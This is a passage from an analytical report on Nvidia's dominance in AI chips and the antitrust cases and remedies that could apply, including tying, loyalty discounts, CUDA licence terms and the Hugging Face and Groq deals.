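Comparisons within China would be more useful. The ban on foreign chips applied to data centres with state funding, so comparing their purchases with those of private companies would give some idea of how much official guidance mattered. Chinese companies' data centres abroad would provide better evidence still, because Beijing's import rules don't apply there. If companies that already had their models running on Ascend at home still chose Nvidia abroad at similar prices, they must have preferred its chips or its software. The American rule of November 2026 will make this harder to study, since it also limits their use of Nvidia's chips abroad.

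## What competition authorities can do

Competition authorities can't act against Nvidia just because it has a large share of the market. In its 1966 Grinnell judgment, the US Supreme Court distinguished between deliberately acquiring or protecting a monopoly, which is illegal, and gaining one through a better product, business skill or historical accident. European law likewise prohibits the abuse of a dominant position but not dominance itself. In the United States, a lawful monopolist may also charge as high a price as it likes. European authorities can treat excessive prices as an abuse but rarely do.

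Lock-in alone is not an offence. In Arthur's model, one technology wins because of the order in which buyers happen to arrive, and its owner would have done nothing wrong. An authority has to show that Nvidia protected its lead by some means other than making better products. With mergers, however, authorities can try to block a purchase that is likely to reduce competition before it does any harm.

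An authority also has to define the market. In the 1945 Alcoa case, an American appeals court thought that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly but doubted that 60% or 64% was. By the estimates given earlier, Nvidia had 89% of merchant chips but only 66% of all accelerators, so a case could depend on whether in-house chips count. (Alcoa also used much of its own aluminium, and the court counted it.)

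### The cases in December 2026

The broadest inquiry is the US Justice Department's, which began under President Biden. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the inquiry covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers. In France, investigators raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023. Umberto Berkani, who heads investigations at the Autorité de la concurrence, said in July 2026 that the case was nearing its end but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

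| Authority | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Nvidia's deals, stakes and sales practices | Investigation open |
| US Justice Department | $20 billion licensing deal with the chip start-up Groq | Under examination, according to reports in September 2026 |
| US Justice Department | $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face | Officials asking questions; Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 |
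| France | Nvidia's conduct | Near its end in July 2026 |
| China | Conditions on the purchase of Mellanox | Preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025, with further investigation to follow |
| European Commission | Purchase of Run:ai | Approved without conditions in December 2024 |

The Justice Department also sent Nvidia subpoenas in late 2026 in a separate criminal investigation into the smuggling of chips to China. Prosecutors are treating Nvidia as a witness, according to AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026).

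### Selling chips and networking together

A company ties two products when it uses its power over one to make customers take the other. Nvidia could do this by refusing to sell GPUs without its networking equipment, or by pricing the two so that buying the equipment elsewhere makes no financial sense.

Pricing alone can shut out a rival. In an example with invented prices, Nvidia charges $80 million for the GPUs in a cluster and $20 million for the network, or $90 million for both. A customer who buys only the GPUs saves $10 million compared with the bundle, so a rival must sell the network for less than that. If an equally good network costs $12 million to make, no rival can win the order without losing money, even though $12 million is well below Nvidia's separate price of $20 million.

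In *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power in Evolving Industries* (2002), Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman argued that tying a product to a complement can protect a monopoly, because a new competitor needs the complement too. Economists had doubted that a monopolist would have a reason to tie. By their reasoning, if every GPU needs one network card, Nvidia can collect its whole profit through the price of the GPU, and a better or cheaper card from another company only makes the GPU worth more. But AMD relies on independent makers of networking equipment, and it would be harder for AMD to match Nvidia's systems if those companies lost most of their sales.

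There is little public evidence that Nvidia does this. The Information reported in 2024 that the Justice Department was looking into whether Nvidia charged more for networking equipment if a customer also bought rivals' chips. Later that year, Reuters reported that the European Commission was asking customers and competitors about bundling. Both reports describe inquiries rather than findings. Nvidia says customers have a choice, and it does sell GPUs that work with other companies' networks. It can also argue that designing all the parts together makes the system faster, which is true. An authority would need contracts and price offers to determine whether customers buy the parts together for the speed or because Nvidia's terms push them to.

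### Pressure on buyers who use rivals

In a shortage, a chip maker can punish a customer by delaying its orders, without writing anything down. Jonathan Ross, the founder of rival chip maker Groq, told The Wall Street Journal in early 2024 that many potential customers feared Nvidia would do this if it learned they were talking to competitors. Ross had an interest in saying so, and has since joined Nvidia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors around the same time that the company allocated its chips fairly and avoided sending them to customers whose data centres weren't ready.

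The threat would be powerful if customers believed it. Take a cloud company that is waiting for 10,000 GPUs, each of which will earn $2 an hour. A three-month delay costs it about $43 million. If it could save $5,000 on each of 1,000 chips by buying them from AMD, it would gain only $5 million. The company would stay with Nvidia unless it thought the chance of a delay was below about 12%, and Nvidia would never have to carry out the threat. (These figures are also invented.)

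Loyalty discounts are easier to document. In 2009 the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, partly for giving computer makers rebates on condition that they bought all or nearly all their processors from Intel. HP, for example, had to buy at least 95% of the processors for its business desktops from Intel. Because every computer maker needed some Intel processors, the Commission's case depended on how much of each customer's business AMD could have won.

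The same calculation applies to accelerators. Suppose Nvidia charges $30,000 for a chip that costs $7,500 to make, and offers 10% off every chip to customers who buy accelerators only from Nvidia. A customer who gives part of its order to a rival loses the discount on the chips it still has to buy from Nvidia, so the rival must compensate the customer for that loss.

| Part of the order the customer could move | Highest price a rival could charge for an equal chip | Discount at which that price falls below $7,500 |
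|---|---|---|
| 50% | $24,000 | 37.5% |
| 30% | $20,000 | 22.5% |
| 10% | $0 | 7.5% |

A chipmaker may offer a customer 10% off all its purchases on the condition that it doesn't buy from rivals. This discount is harmless if the customer can easily move half of its work to other chips. But if CUDA keeps 90% of the work on the chipmaker's hardware, a rival would have to give its chips away to make up for the lost discount. Lock-in isn't illegal, but it can make an otherwise ordinary discount exclude competitors.

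In the Intel case, the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's finding on rebates in 2022 because of errors in the Commission's version of this calculation. The Court of Justice confirmed the judgment in 2024, 15 years after the original decision. The finding that Intel had paid HP, Acer and Lenovo to delay or cancel particular products with AMD's processors stood, and the Commission fined Intel €376 million for those payments in 2023. Emails that promise money for delaying a rival's product are much better evidence than an economic model of a discount.

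### Licence terms against translation layers

Nvidia's licence for its CUDA software forbids users from reverse engineering the output of its tools to translate it for other companies' chips. The clause attracted attention in March 2024, when users noticed it in the files that come with CUDA, though Nvidia had published it online earlier.

The clause is narrower than many reports suggested. It concerns the output of Nvidia's tools, such as the compiled programs that a layer like ZLUDA works with. A company that converts its own source code to AMD's HIP, or compiles it with SCALE, isn't translating that output. Moore Threads, which also offers a conversion tool, said the clause didn't apply to it.

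The clause may also be hard to enforce in Europe. The EU's software directive lets people decompile a program, under certain conditions, to make an independently written program work with it, and it overrides contracts that say otherwise. American law is less clear. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Google could copy the commands of the Java programming platform for Android. The ruling helps anyone who wants to imitate CUDA's commands, but it concerned copyright, and American courts have sometimes enforced contracts in which users gave up their right to reverse engineer.

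Nvidia has a fair case for protecting software that it spent many years developing and gives away to help sell its chips. A rival that runs Nvidia's libraries on another chip gets the benefit without paying. The argument is weaker for programs that customers wrote themselves, because there the clause mainly stops them from moving their own work to other chips.

The clause probably hasn't kept many customers on Nvidia's chips. ZLUDA's biggest legal setback came from its former backer, AMD, which asked Janik to take down the code in 2024. Tuning costs and missing libraries would limit translation layers even without the clause. The clause may still deter large companies, whose lawyers are likely to avoid even a small untested legal risk.

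### Stakes in customers

Nvidia invests in many of the companies that buy its chips. According to its quarterly report, it held $42.8 billion of shares in listed companies in July 2026, as well as stakes in private ones, though some of these companies are suppliers or partners. The report also mentions guarantees and other financing for customers' data centres, and longer payment terms for some large buyers. The biggest known guarantee, of up to $105 billion, is for an OpenAI data-centre lease, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia to Buy Hugging Face for $12.9 Billion in Open-AI Push* (2026).

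Such deals can work as hidden discounts. If a neocloud buys $4 billion of chips and Nvidia overpays by $400 million for a stake in it, the neocloud has in effect received 10% off, while the official price stays the same for everyone else. A guarantee similarly makes loans cheaper. If $105 billion of backing lowered the interest rate on that amount by one percentage point, it would be worth about $1 billion a year to OpenAI, and AMD could hardly offer a guarantee of that size.

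Hidden discounts, including AMD's offer of shares to OpenAI, aren't necessarily bad for competition. They become a problem if the customer has to promise not to use other chips, or expects to lose the discount for using them. So far the largest recipients haven't behaved as though they had made such a promise. OpenAI has ordered chips from AMD and is developing its own with Broadcom. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which uses Google's and Amazon's chips on a huge scale. Neoclouds are a greater concern because they have fewer alternatives, and many rent out almost only Nvidia's GPUs.

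A stake could also distort who gets scarce chips. If Nvidia owns part of one cloud company and none of its competitor, it gains a little when the first company grows at the other's expense. With a 7% stake, that gain is small compared with the profit on the chips themselves. But in a shortage Nvidia makes that profit whichever company it supplies, so even a small stake could determine which one gets the chips.

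Merger rules often don't cover these arrangements. EU merger control applies only if the buyer gains control of a company, which a small stake normally doesn't give. American law covers partial purchases but partly exempts shares held purely as an investment. Jackson and Hogg warn that companies may extend their market power through partnerships that fall below the thresholds for notifying the authorities.

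### Purchases of complements

A chipmaker that buys the maker of a complementary product can change that product so that it mainly benefits the company's own chips instead of all chips. Competition authorities have reviewed several of Nvidia's deals for this reason and reached different conclusions.

The clearest precedent is Nvidia's failed attempt to buy Arm, whose processor designs most of the chip industry licenses. Nvidia agreed to pay $40 billion in 2020 and promised to keep licensing the designs to everyone. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia would be able to hold back its rivals and see the confidential plans for future chips that they have to discuss with Arm. Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later.

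The European Commission approved Nvidia's smaller purchase of Mellanox, for about $7 billion, without conditions in 2019. China's market regulator approved it in 2020 but forbade Nvidia to force customers to buy GPUs and Mellanox products together, and required it to keep supplying China on fair terms and to keep its products compatible with those of other companies. The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024 and announced a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken Chinese competition law, but did not explain which condition it had broken. Nvidia says it complies with the law. If the issue is supply, Nvidia may have been unable to meet both the Chinese condition and American export rules, which prevented it from selling China many of the chips it had promised to supply.

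Run:ai, an Israeli start-up, makes software that divides a company's GPUs among its users so that fewer of them stand idle. Nvidia agreed to buy it in 2024 for a reported $700 million. Run:ai's sales were too small to trigger an EU review, so Italy's competition authority asked the European Commission to take the case. The Commission concluded that Nvidia was probably dominant in data-centre GPUs but approved the deal, because Run:ai had no significant position in its own market and customers had alternatives. After completing the purchase, Nvidia released part of the software as open source.

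Groq was both a possible competitor to Nvidia and a source of useful technology. It designed chips for fast inference, and investors valued it at $6.9 billion in September 2025. Three months later, Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion to license its technology and hired Ross and other leading staff. Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* (2026) describes the licence as non-exclusive, so Groq may license the same technology to others. According to SiliconANGLE, Nvidia then used the technology in its own product, the Groq 3 LPU.

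The form of the deal matters because American law requires companies to report large acquisitions in advance, including exclusive patent licences, but generally not non-exclusive licences or hiring staff. Stanciuc (2026) reports, in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, that the department is examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a review. Nvidia says it didn't buy Groq, which still exists. But a non-exclusive licence would not normally cost almost three times what the whole company had recently been worth. The price makes more sense if the engineers were an important part of the deal. Without them, Groq is a much weaker competitor.

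A deal that avoids review can still be unlawful, and American authorities can challenge acquisitions that companies didn't have to report. But a deal is hard to remedy once engineers have moved, because a court can't order them to return to their old employer, as it could order a company to sell a factory.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the main website on which developers share AI models. According to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), more than 18 million people use it to share over 3 million models, and more than 200,000 companies use it to find, adapt and run them. Hugging Face also maintains widely used open-source software, including Transformers, a library that contains PyTorch versions of most popular models. Google, Amazon and AMD have all worked with Hugging Face to make those models run on their chips.

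Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its yearly revenue. Estrada (2026) concludes that Nvidia is paying for a strategic position rather than the existing business. According to Stan, the Justice Department wants to know whether the purchase would give Nvidia a "fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face's site to hurt rivals.

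Nvidia would have no need to ban other companies' chips, which everybody would notice. Small advantages could be enough:

- Hugging Face's engineers could prepare each new model for Nvidia's chips first and take longer to review code from AMD or Google.
- The button that deploys a model could select an Nvidia GPU unless the user changed it. Hugging Face's paid hosting already runs on Nvidia's GPUs, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports*.
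- Nvidia could see which models were gaining users, and perhaps which ones its rivals were adapting before release, and tune its own software accordingly.

In the earlier model, the large buyer barely preferred the rival's chip once half of the network benefit came from software shared by every chip. If 7% of that half became specific to Nvidia, the buyer would stay with Nvidia, and no one else would switch either. The example started close to the tipping point, so most buyers would be less sensitive. But it shows that a slight bias in shared software can matter more than a large change in chip prices.

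Nvidia could easily afford to lose some of Hugging Face's customers by doing this. Hugging Face's revenue is about $150 million a year. Nvidia makes that much gross profit on $200 million of chips, which is less than 0.05% of its annual data-centre sales at the latest rate. It could recover the whole purchase price by raising those sales 4% for one year.

The price also has an innocent explanation. Free models encourage more companies to run AI themselves, and most of those companies will buy or rent Nvidia's chips even if Hugging Face treats all chips equally. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) reports an analyst's view that Nvidia benefits when the layers above the chip become cheap, and notes how much of Nvidia's revenue comes from seven customers. On this account, Nvidia wants a wider range of buyers, which would also benefit the buyers. TechRepublic's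 *Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face Bet* points out that closer integration can make AI systems simpler to set up but can also make it harder to change suppliers.

Users could also leave Hugging Face. Developers can upload a model's files to several sites, and some, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, already compete with Hugging Face. The European Commission let Microsoft buy GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, in 2018 after similarly concluding that developers would switch if Microsoft made GitHub less open. However, developers can't react to the bias until they notice it, and they publish on Hugging Face partly because everyone else looks there.

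### Testing a promise of openness

Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to all models, clouds and chips, and that "NVIDIA compute will not be required" to use it. That rules out a complete ban on rivals. But he did not promise that other chips would get support as quickly as Nvidia's, or that Nvidia would not look at rivals' data. The promise is only a statement on a company blog, with no fixed term, no independent monitor and no penalty for breaking it.

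An authority could turn it into something measurable:

| What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Days until a popular new model runs well on each company's chips | The delay grows for rivals but not for Nvidia |
| Days until Hugging Face reviews code from each chip maker | Rivals' engineers wait longer than Nvidia's |
| Chips available in paid hosting, and the one selected by default | Rivals' chips disappear or take extra steps to choose |
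| Position in search results | Models tuned for Nvidia's chips move up without becoming more popular |
| Nvidia employees' access to rivals' private files | Any access without the rival's consent |

Somebody would have to record these measurements before the deal closes to provide a baseline. They also need a comparison, because a rival's support might get worse after the purchase for unrelated reasons. Suppose AMD's average delay relative to Nvidia grows from 8 days to 13 on Hugging Face's software, but only from 8 to 9 on vLLM, which Hugging Face doesn't own. AMD's own problems would probably explain one of the five extra days, and Nvidia would need to explain the other four.

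Measuring bias is easier than proving its cause, because Hugging Face may reasonably give more attention to the chips that most of its users have. A rule requiring equal treatment would need to allow for that, perhaps by letting rival chipmakers add support for their own chips and requiring Hugging Face to review their work within a fixed time.

### What happened to Microsoft

In 2001 a US appeals court ruled that Microsoft had illegally protected Windows from Netscape's browser and from Java. Microsoft's methods included contracts that stopped PC makers from removing its browser and deals that rewarded internet providers for promoting it.

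The ruling against Microsoft would help an authority that wanted to protect PyTorch or a site like Hugging Face. The judges didn't require proof that Netscape or Java would have weakened Windows. It was enough that both products were promising threats and that Microsoft's conduct could reasonably have helped to preserve its monopoly. Otherwise a monopolist could escape liability by crushing rivals while they were too small for anyone to know whether they would succeed.

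The judges in the Microsoft case were cautious about product design. They told a lower court to reconsider whether Microsoft had illegally tied its browser to Windows, and to weigh the benefits of integration. They also overturned an order to split the company in two. An authority that objected to how Nvidia combines chips, links and software would face the same caution.

The settlement of the US antitrust case against Microsoft made the company publish technical information and barred it from punishing PC makers that promoted rival software, but by then Netscape had lost most of its users.

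The European Commission imposed two other remedies on Microsoft in 2004, with very different results. The first required Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without its media player, but Microsoft could charge the same price for both versions and hardly anyone bought the reduced one. The second required Microsoft to give competitors the information they needed to make their servers work with Windows PCs. Enforcing this took years of disputes and heavy additional fines, but in 2007 the developers of Samba, a free program for connecting other servers to Windows, got the documentation for a single payment of €10,000. Samba's users could then keep using Windows PCs without buying Microsoft's server software.

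### What each remedy would change

| Remedy | What it could change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a merger | Keeps a complement or a possible rival independent | Does nothing about the lead CUDA already has |
| Unbundling | Lets buyers combine Nvidia's GPUs with other networking equipment | Nvidia can still set prices that favour the bundle |
| Ban on exclusivity and retaliation | Makes it safer for large buyers to try a second supplier | Retaliation is hard to detect in a shortage |
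| Duty to allow interoperability | Makes CUDA programs cheaper to move | Rivals still depend on Nvidia's standard |
| Public money | Improves software that works on every chip | May pay for work that chip makers would do anyway |

A ban on retaliating against customers who buy rival chips may achieve the most with the least interference, because large customers can tip the market and already have the engineers to use those chips. The European Commission used a quick version of this remedy in 2019, when it ordered Broadcom to stop enforcing exclusivity terms for television and modem chips while its investigation continued. Speed matters because Nvidia releases a new product every year and a full case can last more than a decade.

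A duty to allow interoperability could start with the licence clause and extend to technical documentation for Nvidia's links and libraries. American courts seldom force a company to help its competitors. European courts are more willing. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that Google might have to let another company's app work with Android Auto, its system for cars, since Google had built that system for outside apps. That reasoning is less certain to apply to CUDA, which Nvidia built for outside programmers but never for other companies' chips.

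The FTC's 2010 settlement with Intel is a useful model, and Nvidia was one of the companies it protected. Intel had to keep a standard connection for other companies' graphics chips in its processors for at least six years, without limiting those chips' performance. It also had to tell software developers that its compilers might produce slower programs for other companies' processors. Both duties were narrow enough for engineers to check, and neither required Intel to hand over its technology.

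Interoperability works best when combined with better shared software, because easier porting alone isn't enough. In the earlier model, halving the switching cost only lowers a lone user's threshold from 1.10 to 0.95. If shared software also halves the network benefit, the threshold falls to 0.55, and the user switches to a chip with an advantage of 0.6.

Public money could pay for shared software. Suppose 500 companies would each save $1 million if an open-source tool ran well on a second kind of chip, and the work costs $50 million. The total savings would be ten times the cost, but no single company would pay for the work. Chip makers solve part of this problem by funding backends for their own chips. Governments would do more good by funding what chip makers have little reason to fund, such as common test suites, compilers that work on every chip, and machines where volunteers can test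 their code.

The American government has already done something like this for science. Its $1.8 billion Exascale Computing Project supported software for a new generation of supercomputers. This included Kokkos, which lets one program run on Nvidia's, AMD's and Intel's GPUs. The Department of Energy also bought machines with AMD's chips, including Frontier, so the software had a large user. A similar policy would be possible for AI, although AI companies have different needs from physicists. Jackson and Hogg suggest that competition authorities should argue for public investment in open-source technology and shared computing. But if a shared public computer has only Nvidia's GPUs, another group of researchers will learn CUDA by using it.

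### Whether intervention would discourage investment

Nvidia funded CUDA for years before earning much from it. Companies may not build new ecosystems if they expect authorities to take away the rewards of success.

How much a rule that reduces profits deters investment depends on the project. If an ecosystem costs $1 billion to build and has a 10% chance of earning $20 billion, its expected return is $2 billion. A rule that takes away a fifth of the earnings reduces this to $1.6 billion, and a company would still go ahead. If the potential earnings are $11 billion, the same rule reduces the expected return from $1.1 billion to $0.88 billion, which is less than the cost, and the company drops the project. Nvidia's profits have been so large that a modest reduction would probably not have stopped it from creating CUDA, but nobody could have known in 2006 how large they would be.

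The objection that intervention weakens the incentive to invest applies much more to some remedies than others. A duty to share libraries with AMD would take away part of what Nvidia earned by writing them. A ban on delaying the orders of customers who buy from rivals wouldn't, because such delays have nothing to do with the quality of CUDA. Rivals also need an incentive to invest, and a start-up won't spend $1 billion on a chip if customers are afraid to buy it.

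Stricter rules on acquisitions would make risky chip startups less attractive to investors. Groq's investors, for example, funded a risky chip design partly because a large company might one day buy the company. But stricter rules might also lead founders to compete with Nvidia or sell to a smaller rival, either of which would be better for chip buyers.

### National champions

A government that regards Nvidia as a strategic asset may not want its competition authority to weaken it. The US Justice Department declined to comment on the Hugging Face inquiry but said that it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", meaning AI, according to Stan. The government also takes a cut of any H200 sales to China, so it has a direct financial interest in some of Nvidia's business. In November 2026 senior Democrats in Congress opened their own investigation into the administration's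 dealings with Nvidia, as Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reports. Whether the government dropped the antitrust case or sued, one side would now see the decision as political.

If the aim is to keep the world on American chips, a ban on retaliation conflicts with it less than it seems to, because most of the companies that would gain are American too, including AMD, Google and Amazon. Interoperability is harder to reconcile with that aim, since a court that struck down Nvidia's clause on translation would also help Moore Threads and other Chinese companies whose chips imitate CUDA.

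Other governments also have mixed motives. China announced its preliminary finding on Mellanox during trade talks with the United States, and a fine would suit its policy of moving buyers to domestic chips. France wants to limit the industry's dependence on CUDA, but its leading AI company, Mistral, is building its computing capacity with Nvidia GPUs. A French fine wouldn't change that, but an order making it safer or cheaper for Mistral to use a second supplier might.
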